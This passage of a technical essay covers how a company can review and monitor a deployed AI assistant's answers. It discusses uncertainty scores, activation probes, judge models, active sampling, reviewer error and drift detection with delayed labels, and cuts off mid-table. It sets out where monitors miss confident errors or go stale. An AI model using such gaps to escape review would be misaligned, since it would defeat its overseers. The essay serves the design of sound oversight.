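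Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 conference submissions, each with ten aspects. Human ratings of three well-chosen aspects predicted the overall score almost as well as human ratings of all ten, and choosing aspects by how much the AI and people disagreed worked substantially worse. The result is probably somewhat optimistic, because an LLM extracted the human ratings from the same reviews that contained the overall scores. (A check that used separate reviewers for the two gave similar results.)

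Reviewing to measure overlaps least with the other purposes, because the answers that are best for learning or catching errors aren't typical of the rest. To measure how many relevant documents each method had found, Cormack and Grossman used a separate set of documents with known selection probabilities, not the documents the method had selected.

One system can serve all three purposes, but its estimate may be less precise. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (Yu, Theisen and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that suggests which source files engineers should inspect for security flaws, learns from each inspection and estimates how many flawed files remain. In a simulation on 28,750 Firefox files, 271 of which had known flaws, engineers could find 95% of the flawed files by inspecting 5,750 files. But because the tool's estimate was imprecise, engineers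 who relied on it to tell them when they had reached 95% would inspect 8,625 files and find 97%. The files also stayed the same throughout the simulation, whereas an AI assistant's answers keep changing.

A company can use one verdict for several purposes if it records why it selected the answer and with what probability. It can use verdicts on random answers to measure the error rate, train the score and occasionally catch an error. Verdicts on flagged answers catch more errors and can also train the score, but they can't replace the random ones for measuring the error rate.

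## Do uncertainty scores find the errors, and do reviewers recognise them?

A queue that ranks answers by risk needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong, and it helps only if the reviewer then judges the answer correctly. The second and third premises in the case for borrowing assume that both requirements are met.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides a model's uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the item itself, for example when a question is ambiguous, and more data doesn't remove it.

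Suppose many users ask the assistant "When is the deadline?" without saying which deadline they mean. If reviewers accept half the answers, a classifier trained on their verdicts will estimate the chance of a correct answer at about 50%, however many verdicts there are. Uncertainty sampling would therefore keep selecting this question for review. A question about a new tax form may also start at 50%, but a few verdicts could settle whether the assistant's answer is right.

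Scores for LLM answers mix the two kinds of uncertainty. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) notes that variation among a model's answers reflects both the ambiguity of the question and the limits of what the model knows. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), correct answers get higher uncertainty scores when a question has several valid answers, which makes them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. The paper adds that when a question is ambiguous, the model often settles on one interpretation and answers confidently. A review queue based on such scores would include too many good answers to open-ended questions and too few answers based on the wrong interpretation.

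*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining uncertainty scores with information about ambiguity predicted errors better on every model and dataset tested. But the method needs training questions labelled for ambiguity, which a company may not have.

### Substitutes for a probability

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, whereas an LLM gives one to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. "You must file by April 15" and "The deadline is April 15" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Long answers also score low whatever their content. If every token has a probability of 0.98, an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.67 and one of 200 tokens gets 0.02.

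Researchers therefore use substitutes:

| Score | How to compute it | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the logarithms of the token probabilities, or take the lowest | None |
| Self-assessment, or P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" | One more pass through the model |
| Agreement | Generate several more answers and count how many match the first | Several more answers |
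| Judge score | Ask a judge model whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | One pass through the judge |
| Probe | Apply a small classifier to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text | Almost none, after training |

The judge score is

p(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

where q is the probability of each word as the next token. If "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.80. P(True) uses the same formula with "true" and "false".

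The probe in *Confidently Wrong* takes the activations at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averages them over all tokens of the answer to get a vector h. It then calculates σ(w·h + b), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already graded right or wrong.

An even simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Each system audited 750 clinical cases, deciding for instance whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The paper scored the stated confidence by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the systems ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. The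 more accurate systems were no better at ranking their own answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different percentages.

### Errors that look confident

*Confidently Wrong* compares these scores on three small open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a dataset that requires calculations from companies' financial filings, and 1,138 from TAT-QA, a similar dataset. An answer counted as confident if eight further attempts all gave the same result. On FinQA, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong. These confident errors made up about 62% of Qwen's errors, 44% of Gemma's and 13% of Llama's.

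Each routing rule ranks all the answers by one score and sends the lowest to reviewers. With a review budget of 20%, the FinQA results were:

| Share of errors sent to review | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors: P(True) | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| All errors: combined output scores | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| All errors: probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Confident errors: P(True) | 23% | 7% | 22% |
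| Confident errors: combined output scores | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| Confident errors: probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| Confident errors: probe read before the answer | 38% | 30% | 34% |

The combined score comes from a classifier trained on P(True) and the token probabilities. Reviewing a random 20% of answers would catch about 20% of any kind of error. The output scores were only slightly better than random at catching confident errors for Qwen and Gemma, and much worse for Llama, because they directed reviewers to the answers that looked unsure. The internal probes did better, but at least 60% of confident errors still went unreviewed.

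For Llama, the probe caught no more errors overall than the combined output scores. Llama's wrong answers usually varied between attempts, so its outputs already revealed most of its errors. Another rule split reviews between visibly uncertain answers and answers with low probe scores, but it didn't reliably beat the probe alone.

Some of the probe's success comes from surface features of the text. A probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights still reached an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.79 for the trained model.

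The models got 30–40% of the FinQA questions wrong, far more than the 2% in the running example. Among the 5% of Qwen's confident answers with the lowest probe scores, 79% were wrong. If the same cut-off separated right answers from wrong ones equally well in the company's stream, it would select about 168 answers a day, and only 34 of them (20%) would be wrong.

### Small budgets and changed settings

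*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compared a judge score with a probe on the judge's activations. Three open models answered maths problems from two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and judged their own answers. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught 10–49% of the errors and the judge score caught 8–31%. The probe caught more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset.

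Llama got almost half of the MATH problems wrong, so 5% of its answers could contain at most about 10% of its errors. The probe found 10%, close to that maximum, so nearly every answer it selected was wrong.

Gulati and Wunder also prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average share of errors caught across all review budgets from 0% to 100%, so it can hide differences at small budgets. For Qwen on GSM8K, the judge score had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 compared with 0.858), but at a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of the errors and the judge score caught 31%. A company that reviews 2% of its answers should compare the share of errors each score catches at that budget.

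The probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the second dataset. The judge score, which needs no training, beat the transferred probe in five of six tests. The numerical precision of the models' weights and the maximum answer length also differed between the datasets, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. *Confidently Wrong* found a drop of 0.07 to 0.16 between its two financial datasets.

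Neither paper tested drift over time, but a new model version changes the activations a probe uses, so the company should expect to retrain the probe. Gulati and Wunder's probes needed thousands of graded answers. At 200 reviews a day, the company would need 15 days to request 3,000 verdicts, and the last would arrive on day 20. It could use a judge score in the meantime. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so only companies that run the model themselves can use them.

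### How a calibrated score goes stale

To turn a score into a chance of error, the company can group old verdicts by score and calculate the share of wrong answers in each group. Suppose 15% of answers scoring 0.85 were wrong and 5% of those scoring 0.95, and the company flags everything below 0.90. Each day 300 answers score 0.85, and 45 of them are wrong. Then the provider updates the model in a way that raises its scores, and the same 300 answers score 0.95, though 45 are still wrong. The company stops flagging them and, going by the old error rates, expects only 15 errors among them. If reviewers see only flagged answers, the company gets no verdicts on these 300 with which to correct those rates.

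Picking the 200 lowest scores each evening would avoid this problem if every score rose by the same amount. It wouldn't help if scores rose only on some topics, or if a change in the law made confident answers wrong. Verdicts on randomly chosen answers can reveal both problems, but they arrive five days late.

The judge model can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by replacing the judge with a smaller model or giving it a stricter scoring prompt. To detect such a change without human reviewers, the company could have the judge rescore the same 100 old answers every day. The answers are fixed, so if their scores shift by more than usual, the judge has changed.

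### Hard for the model and hard for people

In *Confidently Wrong*, a program graded the answers, so an error counts as caught if it would reach a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer would recognise it. Active learning usually assumes that the labeller is correct.

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, tested learning methods with labels from real people. Nine or ten crowd workers sorted each of three sets of 3,000 texts into categories. On average they were right about 74% of the time for news articles, 79% for consumer complaints and 57% for film plots. Sampling by entropy made the labels worse:

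| Share of requested labels that were correct | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Items with the highest entropy | 66% | 67% | 50% |

Each result averages only three runs, so any one of these gaps could be chance, but all three point the same way.

Hard cases may also be unpleasant to review. In *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ten analysts at a financial company to look for emails that might leak confidential data. The analysts saw subject lines and file names but not the text of the emails. Citing earlier work, Chung and colleagues warn that cases on which the model is uncertain can frustrate analysts, who will probably be uncertain about them too. The researchers gave each analyst 14 high-risk emails a day but only three uncertain ones and three random ones, partly because finding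 real anomalies may be more motivating.

The study didn't measure frustration directly. Four of the ten analysts reported trouble staying motivated, but they were reviewing mostly high-risk emails. In the team whose members all labelled the same emails, confidence tended to be lower and more variable on the uncertain ones. That team received no feedback during the eight days, and agreement among its members fell over that time.

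### What reviewer mistakes cost

Suppose the company's reviewers miss 10% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones. Among 200 flagged answers, of which 40 are wrong, they correctly reject 36 and mistakenly reject 8. Among 200 random answers, of which 4 are wrong, they correctly reject 3.6 on average and mistakenly reject 9.8. The error rate estimated from the random reviews would be 6.7% instead of 2%. These reviewers therefore catch flagged errors fairly reliably, but their rejections greatly overstate a low error rate.

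Chatrath and colleagues calculate how much review a company needs to reach a target reliability:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those cases that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If 85% of all cases must end up right and the AI is right on 80% of accepted cases, reviewers need to see half of all cases when h = 90% and every case when h = 85%.

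In the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. Across 16 systems and 31 reliability targets, an average of 53.0% of cases needed review. That average rose to 65.1% when they lowered h to 85% and to 76.3% when they lowered it to 80%. With h at 80%, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target required a review of every case.

These are calculations, and no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues also acknowledge that cases sent for review may be harder than average. If reviewers do 5 to 7 points worse on uncertain cases, as the crowd workers did, a company that measures its reviewers on typical cases will plan for too little review.

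Improving the AI's flags and improving the reviewers can help equally. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. It assumes the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those flagged. Lowering either figure to 60% leaves 17 jurisdictions able to meet the target through AI-flagged reviews alone. In both cases, reviewers correct 48% of detectable errors (0.8 × 0.6).

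### Workload and fatigue

Asking reviewers to work faster can reduce the number of errors they catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that if the outputs that need review take more time than reviewers have, either some go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Suppose reviewers check 200 flagged answers a day, 40 of which are wrong, and recognise 90% of the errors, so they catch 36. If they check 400 in the same time, they see 80 errors and must recognise 45% of them to catch as many. If they recognise only 40%, they catch 32. The share of answers they reject also falls, which makes the assistant look more accurate.

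The evidence on fatigue is weak. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked 1,054 people to judge news texts, including whether a machine had written them, and reports that accuracy fell after about 30 items. But the study collected only 2,318 judgements, an average of just over two per person, so few people can have judged 30. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear change between the start and end of its judging sessions. Both studies concern spotting AI writing, which is a different task from checking facts.

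A company can measure its own reviewers instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether people catch them, and rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. If the company plants five errors a day for 20 days and reviewers catch 80 of the 100, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. The planted errors take up 2.5% of the review budget. They may be easier to spot than natural errors, so the estimate could be too high. The company should also include answers it knows are right, to measure how often reviewers reject them.

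### Rising standards

Reviewers can also become stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The average share was 17.1%. The share also rose among people who kept voting, and people who joined later were stricter from their first vote.

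Voters wrote their own questions, so harder questions could explain part of the increase, but easy English questions also showed an increase, of 1.30 points a month. Reviewers with written criteria might drift less than these voters, who had none.

To the company, stricter reviewers would look like a worse assistant. Chen and colleagues reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month by measuring the trend on other unchanged models and subtracting it. The company could do something similar by mixing ten old answers whose facts are still current into each day's reviews, without identifying them. If reviewers reject more of these answers than before, their standard has changed.

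Preferences were more stable than verdicts. In 2024, voters who chose one of the two answers picked the stronger model's answer as often at the end of the period as at the start. The company could therefore ask reviewers to compare old and new answers side by side when it releases a new version.

### A second review or another answer

Because a verdict can be wrong, the company could ask for a second one, but that uses a review that could have gone to a new answer. The evidence on which use is better is mixed. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that a second label for the same item helped predict how other people would label it, but the next one helped only about a third as much. In its simulations, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budgets. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that also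 favours new items when budgets are large, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons.

However, Totakura and colleagues found that methods collecting several labels per item tended to train better classifiers. On film plots, where labels were least accurate, the best method labelled only about four items per round, while random selection labelled about 20.

Combining verdicts can also do harm if the rule is poor. In Chung and colleagues' study, the team's shared model did no better than the models trained by individual analysts. The team counted an email as anomalous if at least two of the five analysts said so. If each analyst independently flags 20% of harmless emails, this rule flags 26% of them, while a majority rule would flag 6%.

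If the first reviewer accepted a flagged answer, the company is more likely to catch an error by reviewing a new flagged answer than by having the accepted one reviewed again. With the error rates assumed above, the chance is 18% for the new answer and about 2% for the second review.

Second reviews are more useful for random answers that the first reviewer rejected. If reviewers check 50 random answers a day, they would reject about 3.4, although only one is wrong. If a rejection counts only when a second reviewer agrees, about 0.9 rejections remain, which gives an error rate of 1.9%. These second reviews add three or four reviews a day.

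That calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Totakura and colleagues found 89 news articles that every worker labelled incorrectly. One reported that currency traders expected the dollar to fall. Nine of ten workers labelled it "business", but the official label was "world". More reviewers wouldn't have changed the result, and the workers' answer seems at least as reasonable as the official one. When reviewers repeatedly disagree with each other or with the official answer, clarifying the criteria may help the company more than collecting more verdicts.

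## Estimating the present error rate from selected and delayed reviews

When a company chooses which answers to review in order to catch errors, it reviews too many risky ones to read the assistant's error rate directly from the results. It can correct for this if it plans its reviews with that correction in mind. Its ability to correct for verdicts that are five days old depends on how fast the error rate changes, which it usually doesn't know.

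### Weighting each verdict

Suppose reviewers check 100 of the day's 500 flagged answers and 100 of its 9,500 unflagged ones, picked at random within each group. They find 20 errors among the flagged answers and one among the unflagged, or 21 errors in 200 reviews. This 10.5% error rate is about five times the true rate of 2%. The company could raise the figure to 20% by reviewing only flagged answers, or lower it to 1% by reviewing only unflagged ones.

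To correct the figure, the company can weight each verdict by the number of answers it represents. A flagged answer had a selection probability of 100/500, so each reviewed one represents 5. An unflagged answer had a selection probability of 100/9,500, so each reviewed one represents 95. The weighted total is 20 × 5 + 1 × 95 = 195 errors in 10,000 answers, or 1.95%.

This estimate depends heavily on one verdict. It would be 2.9% if reviewers had found a second unflagged error, and 1% if they had found none. If the true rate is 2%, reviewers will find no unflagged errors on about 35% of days and two or more on about 28%.

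In general, let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right, let ξᵢ be 1 if a reviewer checks it and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be its selection probability. The inverse-probability estimate for N answers is

(1/N) Σ ξᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

Since ξᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the average of ξᵢ/πᵢ over many selections is πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1. Each answer therefore contributes yᵢ on average, and the estimate averages to the true error rate, however bad the score is. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces the method to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). Researchers with missing data often have to guess the selection probabilities, but Kim points out that whoever plans a review sets them and so knows them exactly.

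The method fails if some answers have no chance of selection. If all reviews go to flagged answers, the estimate averages 1% whether the unflagged answers contain 100 errors or 1,000. The same problem arises if the company reviews the 200 riskiest answers every evening, because every other answer then has a selection probability of 0. Very small probabilities can also make the estimate swing widely. An answer with a 0.2% chance of selection gets a weight of 500, so finding one error in such an answer adds 5 percentage points to the day's estimate.

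The company also has to wait for every verdict it requested. If it calculates the rate too early, the slow verdicts on hard cases will be missing, and πᵢ doesn't account for that. The age of the estimate therefore depends on how long the slowest verdicts take.

### Adding a model's predictions

Inverse-probability weighting ignores what a score or a judge model predicts about the answers that nobody reviews. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use those predictions and correct them with the reviews:

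(1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of answers, f(Xᵢ) is the prediction for answer i, Yᵢ is the reviewer's verdict and π(Xᵢ) is the selection probability. Suppose a model's predictions for a day's 10,000 answers add up to 150 errors, and reviewers check 200 answers chosen at random. The model predicted 3 errors among those 200, but reviewers find 4. Each reviewed answer has a weight of 50, so the correction is (4 − 3) × 50 = 50, and the estimate is 200 errors, or 2%. The correction would be negative if reviewers found fewer errors than the model predicted.

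The estimate is right on average whatever the quality of the predictions. Their quality affects the variance, which is

(1/n) × (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f(X))² × (1/π(X) − 1)])

The first term would remain even if people reviewed every answer, because a day's error rate varies by chance around the long-run rate. The second term shrinks as the predictions get closer to the verdicts.

Good predictions are hard to get when errors are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong. With 200 random reviews and no predictions, the standard error of the estimated error rate is about 1 percentage point. Adding predictions from a judge model that flagged half of the wrong answers and no right ones would reduce it to about 0.7 points. If the judge also flagged 100 of the 9,800 right answers, the standard error would return to about 1 point.

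Kim calculates how many human reviews a judge model can replace. If the judge rates N outputs and people review a random share π of them, the estimate is as precise as n* human reviews alone when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π]

R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. With R² at 0.70, matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes about 92 reviews if the judge rates 400 outputs, and 65 if it rates 2,000. However many outputs the judge rates, the number never falls below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60. In the running example, the flag explains only about 9% of the variation in verdicts, so even with unlimited flagged and unflagged answers to compare, the company would need at least 183 random reviews to match the precision of 200.

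### Which answers to sample more often

The company can also reduce the variance by making each answer's selection probability, π, proportional to e, the typical gap between prediction and verdict for answers of that kind. An answer contributes roughly e²/π to the variance, so raising π slightly reduces its contribution in proportion to e²/π². If this reduction were larger for one answer than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first would improve the estimate. The best allocation therefore makes e²/π² the same for every answer.

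That is why active statistical inference selects uncertain answers for review more often. If the predicted chance of an error is 20% for flagged answers and about 1% for unflagged ones, the typical gaps between prediction and outcome are √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 and about 0.1. A flagged answer should therefore be about four times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one.

In practice, nobody knows e in advance. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès make the selection probability proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a "yes". This makes a flagged answer 19 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one, far more than the ideal ratio of four. With 200 reviews, it gives the same split as the first example, 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers.

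Zrnic and Candès warn that a model may report almost no uncertainty about an answer it gets badly wrong, which gives that answer a tiny selection probability and a huge weight. They therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

π_mixed = (1 − τ) × π + τ × π_uniform

Any τ above zero gives every answer some chance of selection. In some tests τ was chosen from past data, and in others it was set to 0.5. With τ = 0.5 and a 2% budget, every answer has at least a 1% chance of selection, so no weight exceeds 100. The table shows what different splits would do for the company.

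| How 200 reviews are split | Errors found on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all answers | 4 | 0.98 |
| 37 flagged, 163 unflagged | 9 | 0.82 |
| 55 flagged, 145 unflagged (τ = 0.5) | 13 | 0.84 |
| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged (τ = 0) | 21 | 0.98 |
| 150 flagged, 50 unflagged | 31 | 1.37 |
| 200 flagged | 40 | No valid estimate |

Mixing in uniform sampling gives nearly the best precision available. The even split is as precise as random sampling and finds five times as many errors, so a company that wants both to measure the error rate and to catch errors might prefer it. Going beyond the even split to catch more errors makes the estimate worse.

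Kim's results also suggest that the exact split of reviews matters less than avoiding a bad one. In one example, a judge model predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 outputs (R² = 0.8) and poorly for the other half (R² = 0.3). The best design needs 94 human reviews, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Reviewing 150 from the first half and 45 from the second is just as precise but takes 195 reviews. Reviewing both halves at the same rate would take about 101, so the best design saves only 7%. Across the cases Kim examined, the largest saving over a single rate was 12.9%.

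Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels that classical sampling needs, in tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins. The company shouldn't expect similar savings, because its score predicts individual errors so poorly. The method's confidence intervals also rely on large samples. With 20 flagged errors and one unflagged error, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 7 to 384 errors a day, although reviewers have already found 21. The upper end is unreliable too, since one error in 100 reviews is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.4% among the unflagged answers, or 517 errors. Pooling a week or two of verdicts helps, but the result is then an average over that period.

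### When the scores are poor

A poor score can make active sampling worse than random sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, deal with this by choosing a point on a path between the two. One such path, which did best in their comparison, is geometric:

π_ρ ∝ π^(1 − ρ) × π_uniform^ρ

At ρ = 0 the company samples by uncertainty alone, and at ρ = 1 it samples uniformly. Setting ρ = 0.5 would lower the ratio of flagged to unflagged selection probabilities from 19 to √19, or about 4.4. That gives the split of 37 and 163 reviews, the most precise in the table.

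The method first uses early labels to estimate how large the prediction errors are for different kinds of item. It then chooses the ρ that gives the lowest variance in the worst case, allowing those estimates to be wrong by up to a limit set by cross-validation. With few early labels the limit tends to be wide, so the method stays close to uniform sampling. As the estimates improve, it moves towards sampling by uncertainty.

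Li and colleagues illustrate this with 7,000 artificial items and 1,400 labels. They made the score underestimate the prediction errors in the middle of the range and overestimate them on both sides. The results are in effective sample sizes, meaning the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same precision:

| Method | Effective sample size | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1,400 | |
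| Active sampling | 1,213 | −13.3% |
| Robust sampling | 1,491 | +6.5% |
| Robust sampling, guarding only the middle of the range | 1,495 | +6.8% |

The robust method therefore turned a moderate loss into a small gain. On survey, census and text data, Li and colleagues found it essentially never worse than the other two. They proved that it can't be worse if the sample is large and the method finds the best ρ, but they acknowledge that a badly chosen limit can leave it too close to uniform sampling or too far from it. Drift adds another difficulty, because the company would judge how good today's score is from verdicts at least five days old.

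Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call active inference brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy. They learn a smooth curve relating selection probability to uncertainty, instead of making the two proportional. They tested this on chest X-rays, comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. The effective sample size was up to nearly three times the number of labels collected. A curve also makes sense for the company, since its best selection probabilities rise roughly with the square root of the predicted risk.

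All these estimators avoid systematic error and accept whatever variance remains. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias in return for less variance. They model how often a judge catches wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. If it does so at rates c and a, and it rejects a share s of all answers, the error rate is

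(s − a)/(c − a)

The company's flag catches 50% of wrong answers (c) and marks 4.08% of right ones (a) and 5% of answers overall. The formula gives (5 − 4.08)/(50 − 4.08) = 2%. If the company mistakenly put a at 3%, it would get 4.3%, so a small mistake about the judge more than doubles the estimate. Shen and colleagues limit such mistakes by estimating the error rate, c and a together, while keeping c and a within ranges that the human labels make plausible. On artificial and real evaluation tasks, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

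Shen and colleagues assume that the judge behaves the same on human-labelled answers as on the rest. After the update that added 300 unflagged errors a day, the flag would catch only 20% of errors and still mark 5% of answers. With the old values of c and a, the company would still estimate an error rate of 2% when the true rate was 5%.

### Prediction-powered monitoring

A monitor has to repeat the estimate as new answers arrive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many predicted ones at every time step. The estimate for a step is

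η × (predicted error rate on unlabelled items) + (true error rate on labelled items) − η × (predicted error rate on labelled items)

The parameter η controls how much the estimate relies on a judge model. The method sets η from the last 60 steps, according to how well the judge's labels have tracked the human ones. Suppose η is 1 and the judge calls 6% of the unlabelled answers wrong. On the labelled answers, the judge calls 5% wrong and people call 2% wrong. The estimated error rate is then 6 + 2 − 5 = 3%.

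The monitor averages these estimates over all steps since deployment and calculates a lower bound on the average error rate. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds account for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level. The tests used a rather high default level of 25%.

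In the language-model test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. From step 200 the researchers introduced questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The monitor that also used predicted labels raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. This shortened the wait after the crossing from 250 steps to 220. Better judges shortened it further, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge the alarm came at about step 450.

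Like the average that DDM uses, the average since deployment responds slowly to a change after a long stable period. Suppose the assistant has been wrong 2% of the time for 95 days when the rate jumps to 5%. Five days later, the average is only 2.15%. If the company tolerates a rise of 1 percentage point, the average won't cross 3% until 48 days after the jump, even with perfect labels. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect lasting deterioration, and they cite other methods that track the current rate. The company could restart the average at each release. The monitor also assumes that each step's labels arrive within the step, so a five-day label delay would postpone every alarm by five days.

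### A bound that triggers a fallback

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* proposes an "active risk certificate", an upper bound on the error rate in a recent window. The controller samples items uniformly from the window, obtains their labels and adds a safety margin to the sample's error rate. If the result is below a limit, the system keeps running and may make adjustments that use few resources. If it is above the limit, the system hands some items to people instead of answering them, and the controller schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

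The bound has to hold at every check. An ordinary 95% bound would fail about once in 20 checks, so the controller divides a total failure probability δ among all future checks. Check number t gets

δ_t = 0.61 × δ/t²

With δ = 5%, the first check gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, and the whole series adds up to 5%. The safety margin for n labels is

√(ln(1.645 × n²/δ_t)/(2n))

For the company's 200 daily reviews, this margin is 19 percentage points at the first check and 24 at the hundredth. If reviewers found four errors in 200 random answers, the first bound would be 21%. The company couldn't certify that its error rate was below 20%, the limit in the paper's tests, although the true rate is 2%. To cut the margin to 1 point at the first check, it would need about 138,000 verdicts. The margin is so wide partly because the formula doesn't account for errors being rare. For a single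 check, an exact calculation from four errors in 200 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.5%.

In the tests, the certificate prevented most periods of excessive error. On a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, the controller exceeded the 20% error limit at no time step with the certificate and at seven without it. A system that only raised alarms exceeded it at 46. These results are hard to reconcile with the published formula. The controller requests at most 64 labels at once, and 64 labels give a margin of at least 31 percentage points, which is larger than the limit itself, so it could certify safety only by pooling labels from several requests.

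The fallback would also be difficult for the company, because if the bound exceeded the limit, the assistant would hand answers to reviewers who can check only 2% of them. Withholding answers or returning to an earlier version would be more realistic.

The guarantee requires uniform sampling, so it doesn't hold for reviews of flagged answers. The paper suggests reserving a small share of the labels for uniform sampling when the rest are used for other purposes, much like the company's random reserve.

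The theorem's guarantee is for a window that ends now, but when labels are delayed by d steps, the published procedure samples from a window that ended d steps ago. According to an appendix, the guarantee still holds because a delay changes only when labels arrive, not which items the controller samples. That is true for the window the labels came from, but not for the items that have arrived since.

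In the tests this gap was small because the window contained 1,024 items and the delay was 50, so the old and current windows shared 974 items. Their error rates can't differ by more than 50/1,024, or 4.9 percentage points, and adding this to the margin would make the bound valid for the current window. When the researchers doubled the delay to 100, the controller exceeded the limit once and took 78 steps to recover from drift, compared with 54 with no delay. But if the company's window covers one day and its labels arrive five days late, the two windows share no items, and the extra margin would be 100 percentage points.

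Old labels are also easier to reuse for a classifier than for an assistant. When *Drift-to-Action Controllers* changes its classifier, it can test the new version on old items, because the correct category of an image stays the same. A reviewer's verdict applies to one particular answer, so if a new version of the assistant answers the same question differently, the old verdict doesn't show whether the new answer is right. The company could reuse old reviews more easily if reviewers also wrote down the correct answer.

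### What can change in five days

Suppose the company knows that its error rate never moves by more than v percentage points a day. Then today's rate is within 5v percentage points of the rate five days ago. If v is 0.1, that adds 0.5 points of uncertainty in each direction, even if people have reviewed every answer from the earlier day.

No estimator can do better without a further assumption. Two companies could both have had an error rate of 2% five days ago, with one rate since rising by 0.1 points a day to 2.5% and the other falling to 1.5%. If the changes affect only whether answers are right, both companies can have identical old verdicts, and identical questions and scores today. Any method then gives both the same estimate, which must be off by at least 0.5 points for one of them. If v has no limit, old verdicts don't restrict the second company's present rate at all. Reweighting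 for input drift avoids this problem only by assuming that the error rate for each kind of question has stayed the same.

Pooling several days of verdicts reduces the sampling error but makes the average verdict older. With v at 0.1 and reviews drawn at random, the company's options look like this (all margins in percentage points, with a 95% margin for sampling):

| Label delay | Reviews a day | Days pooled | Sampling margin | Drift margin | Total |
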